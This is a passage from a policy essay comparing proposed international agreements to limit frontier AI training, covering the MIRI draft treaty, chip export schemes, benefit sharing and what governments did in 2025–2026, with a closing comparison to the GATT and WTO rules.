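It follows that the few states with much to trade should agree among themselves and owe the others nothing. This fits the present distribution of chips quite well, but besides the United States and China, the group would need to include the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which makes advanced chip-making equipment. Their agreement would cover only the dangers that limits on training could prevent, since people can misuse or modify a published model with far fewer chips than it takes to train one. Extra members could block decisions only if the rules gave them a veto.

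The weakest claim seems to be that controlling supply would be enough. Owners can move chips they have already bought, and developers can rent computing power abroad. If the United States and China banned the largest training runs, a company could move to a country that hadn't signed the agreement. Even a country with no researchers or chip industry of its own could host the company if it had electricity, a site and a government willing to ignore the training. Aarne and Petrie argue that most real-world goals would require some assurance that "all relevant actors" were following the rules.

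A state that can't build frontier AI may still be able to offer a promise never to host work the agreement forbids. It may get little in return if its partners expect it to behave that way anyway. The same applies to Singapore's promise to keep its duties at zero and a non-nuclear state's promise not to build a bomb.

A promise not to host forbidden projects is also hard to value. Suppose a developer could take a forbidden project to any of 20 countries. If 19 of them sign and the developer moves to the last one, the 19 promises have prevented nothing. The last promise is worth as much as the whole ban, so every country would like to sign last. Members would probably do better to offer all possible hosts the same terms at once and to supply new chips only to countries that join.

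The set of possible host countries will change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. A one-gigawatt site's share of the world total would then fall from about 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and inspectors could more easily overlook it. If developers also learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips, more countries could host the training.

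For now, the 24 countries where the Oxford census found training chips are a better starting list than all 193 UN members, but the list would also need to include countries with private clusters or large projects under way. Tonga, for example, is unlikely to host a 100-megawatt data centre, which would need many times the power its grid supplies. A developer could bring its own gas turbines, but other governments would probably notice the shipments.

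A small state could instead offer companies its legal jurisdiction, as Nauru does when it sponsors a seabed-mining company. An AI developer might register in such a state and rent chips elsewhere, but the government of the country where the chips are located could still inspect them or shut them down. Tonga's promise would therefore add only a little security. Tonga would also give up almost nothing by making it, so even a small payment could be enough.

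## Proposed AI agreements and the conduct of governments

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for agreements on frontier AI. Nearly all require states that can't build such AI to promise not to host dangerous work, but few identify anyone who would compensate them for it. Most would secure the promise by denying chips or trade to states that refuse, or by letting the leading powers decide for everyone.

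### Two governments in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose.

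An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. The two countries would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto the work of the technical staff. They would pay the whole budget, so a poor member would owe nothing. But they could also amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

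Every member would have to ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the banned level.

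These rules would require almost nothing of Tonga. However, members must also ban research that makes training more efficient, and a state without large data centres could matter here. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 41 in five years, and many more countries could host the training.

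In return, members could own AI chips under supervision and keep using existing AI. Outsiders would get no chips and might face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities if they had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other state. That seems plausible for Tonga but less so for India or France, which could demand a seat on the council. The draft allows the council to grow but leaves the choice of new members to negotiation. Taiwan is a special problem because China doesn't recognize it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan follow the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

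A small member would have to take a lot on trust. It could ask for an inspection of a suspicious American data centre, but the council must approve inspections unanimously, so the United States could apparently block it. China could then rely on its own intelligence services, but the small member probably wouldn't have that option. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign, and they propose starting with transparency measures and building up in stages.

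States outside such an agreement could also affect how long it lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that NATO's members and China sign but some less capable states don't. An outsider that bought enough chips could catch up quickly, since the fastest large data centre to date took around four months to build. A signatory that had to give a year's notice before leaving could fall behind, so Finke recommends four months. In Finke's account, little besides reputation would hold the great powers to the agreement.

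A country could therefore gain bargaining power by threatening to build advanced AI, much as China and India did by threatening to produce CFCs. But carrying out the threat would cost far more with AI. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a leading AI cluster cost $3 billion in 2025.

### Chips and trade only for states that comply

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would check whether each state regulates frontier AI properly. Only states that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced chips, but a state that failed could try again after improving its rules. The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

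The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run this scheme by themselves, because many steps in making these chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each type of nuclear equipment that exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects the five to refuse to sell chips to any "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules.

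Belfield expects the chips a country already has to go out of date within months or years, so developers must keep buying new ones to stay competitive. Having outdated chips wouldn't stop a group that only wants to train one dangerous model and can wait.

Belfield also considers the objection that the agreement would make smuggling more profitable. He notes that current export controls already encourage smuggling and that most assessments found the amounts small, though Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 makes this less reassuring. He concedes that the agreement would divide states into haves and have-nots, as the NPT does, and that Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

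The most serious danger may be that excluded states turn to China. Belfield replies that American controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would at least give China a way to earn access to them. But he also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and China would have little reason to accept their verdict. China has few AI chips to spare for other countries, but it can offer them models, so a state that loses access to chips can still get AI.

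Exclusion also has no effect on a country that doesn't want what the others withhold. Comoros buys no large clusters of AI chips, so it would lose nothing by failing the agency's test.

Trager and colleagues suggested a wider penalty in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Certified states would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions or to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. These restrictions could greatly reduce a car-exporting country's sales but would barely affect a country that exports cloves.

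*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these and other proposals and finds that their thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would pass the lowest threshold in about 42 minutes and the highest in about 289 days. The lowest would put university laboratories in many countries under international rules, while the highest would affect few organisations outside the leading states.

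Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold only if auditors checked the models and the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Countries with such institutes at the time included Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. A country without one would presumably have little say. It would benefit if the network stopped a dangerous model, but global inequality is outside the paper's scope. Safety tests for models are also immature, and Britain's institute has said that it can't certify a system as safe.

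### Sharing the benefits

Leading states could instead reward others for cooperating. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or build AI systems for people whom companies serve badly. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that rich states and companies could share: the means of developing AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and the money made from AI. They could require recipients to follow safety rules in return for any of these, which would make the sharing an exchange rather than a gift.

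The cost would depend on the recipient's population. Giving every Tongan access to a leading model would be cheap. But Dennis and colleagues note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. A hypothetical fund of $10 billion a year would give each of them about $14 a year.

The benefits promised in AI agreements may never arrive. Companies and governments have other uses for the money, and promises to share technology have a poor record under the seabed and nuclear treaties. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who gets which benefits. It also mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to donating part of any enormous profits. This promise can't pay for a state's cooperation today, because the profits may never come.

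Dennis and colleagues reply that donors could immediately offer low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for health or farming, while governments discuss larger schemes. This is sensible aid but a weak bargain, because donors can't easily take back an internet cable, and a country could accept one without promising anything about frontier AI.

Countries may also get some of the benefits without signing. Dennis and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and several of its competitors are available in most of the world. A government whose citizens already use them will ask for something better in return for its signature, such as lower prices, more computing power or a guarantee against being cut off.

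Better access can increase danger, because a recipient could misuse a powerful model or let someone steal it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is a good reason to provide money or supervised online access rather than a copy of the model. But online access leaves the supplier in control, and they warn that a powerful state could use that control to force unrelated concessions. A leading state might even see this as an advantage of benefit sharing.

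### Building a model together

The joint project that Abecassis and colleagues propose for middle powers comes closest to the exchange of concessions in trade. Each member would contribute money, computing power, data or researchers, and receive guaranteed access to the resulting models. The founders would settle the terms, and appointed managers would run the project. One option is to give more access to members that contribute more.

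The memo projects that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. A state's share at a ten-thousandth of that would be about $2 million, which even a very small government might manage, but proportional access would give it only a ten-thousandth of the benefit. The memo also allows for looser research partnerships but does not specify what those partners would receive. States outside the project would face no penalty, but they would have to rely on American or Chinese models or fall behind.

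The project would rely on American chips, so the US government could hold it up. Abecassis and colleagues recognise this and say that ending the dependence would take separate investment in chip-making. They also argue that a group of governments would find it harder than a single one to keep a model from others. That should help poorer countries get access, but it could also make a dangerous model harder to hold back.

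*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a more tightly guarded joint project. The project would give some influence and a share of the benefits to states that the AI race had sidelined. But it would choose researchers for their expertise, subject to security checks, and would represent different countries only as far as possible. A small state might therefore receive the benefits without having anyone inside the project.

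| Design | Who decides | What a state without frontier AI must do | What it gets | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China halt | The United States and China | Ban forbidden training and research; admit inspectors | Supervised chips and existing AI | No chips, sanctions, possibly force |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers, advised by an agency | Regulate frontier AI and track chips | The right to import advanced chips | No large imports of them |
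| Certification | An international body | Adopt and enforce its standards | Normal trade with certified states | Limits on trade in AI goods and chips |
| Conditional treaty | A network of safety institutes | Allow audits of large training runs | Protection from dangerous models | Much the same protection, unless members add penalties |
| Benefit sharing | The donors | Possibly follow safety rules | Resources, access or money | Whatever the market provides |
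| Joint development | The founding members | Contribute | Guaranteed access | Reliance on others' models |

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

No government has adopted any of these designs. The United States came fairly close to Belfield's in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries were limited to roughly 50,000 each, and China and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. President Trump's administration dropped the rule in May, before its main limits took effect, and began negotiating with governments one at a time.

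The United Arab Emirates benefited from this change. It agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as its own and to tighten its controls on smuggling, in return for a path to large supplies of chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, and the same number to Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Gulf states had capital and energy to offer. A country with neither could not have made this deal, though the American limits on chips had hardly affected such countries.

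In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Belfield had assumed in 2024 that bipartisan support would keep the export controls in place for the foreseeable future. Suppliers can't use chips to enforce safety rules if the most important supplier accepts money instead of compliance.

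The larger meetings produced little that governments could enforce. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit also produced a voluntary charter on wider access to AI, which does not require anyone to supply computing power or money.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, which gives poorer regions a place in assessing the risks. The United States opposed the members' appointment and lost the vote by 117 to 2. The defeat placed no obligations on it, because the panel only gives advice and the Dialogue can't bind anyone.

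| Event | What was exchanged | Between whom | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf chip deals | Chips for investment and security controls | The United States with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Buyers must obey their licences; Washington can refuse new ones |
| H200 sales | Chips for a share of revenue | The United States and approved Chinese buyers | Only through licences |
| Pax Silica | Promises to cooperate on supply chains | The United States and its partners | No |
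| New Delhi summit | Voluntary promises | Over 80 countries and organisations | No |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Nothing; they provide advice and a forum | All UN members | No |
| China's proposed AI organisation | An offer to share technology and experience | China and possible members | The proposal binds nobody |
| US–China dialogue | Promises to talk and to open an incident channel | The United States and China | No announced limits on AI |

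China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered to share Chinese AI products and experience, especially with the global South. This gives poorer countries an alternative to American offers, and they may be able to use each power's offer to seek better terms from the other.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China, the two states that MIRI would put in charge, had agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. This resembles the early stage that Scher and colleagues recommend, in which governments build confidence before they accept limits. The dialogue doesn't yet give either country a way to check what the other is training, and it doesn't include other states.

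### How these designs compare with the GATT

The proposed agreements borrow mainly from arms control. Belfield starts from the NPT and its inspectors, and MIRI's draft adapts clauses from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Cold War treaties. The comparison with the GATT that follows is therefore inferred from how the agreements work.

The Gulf deals resemble tariff bargaining without the MFN rule, because Kenya gets nothing when the United States licenses chips for the Emirates. Certification would be closer to MFN treatment, because every state that met the standard would get the same access whatever the size of its market. But access would be conditional, and a poor country might need money and trained officials to qualify. An AI agreement could let such countries delay meeting its requirements until they receive help, as the Trade Facilitation Agreement does.

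Small states would have less formal power under MIRI's draft than they have in the WTO, because only members of the proposed council would get a veto. Two governments could act much faster than the WTO's 166 members, which matters if AI develops quickly. But those two could also change the terms after every other country had given up its AI chips.

Trade limits on uncertified states could also violate the GATT's MFN rule and Article XI, which bans most import and export restrictions other than duties. Governments would have to justify the limits under the exceptions for security or for protecting human life. China brought a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that they were a matter of national security. A small state that lost its trade under a certification scheme could also bring a complaint, but it would have as much trouble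 enforcing a ruling as Antigua did.
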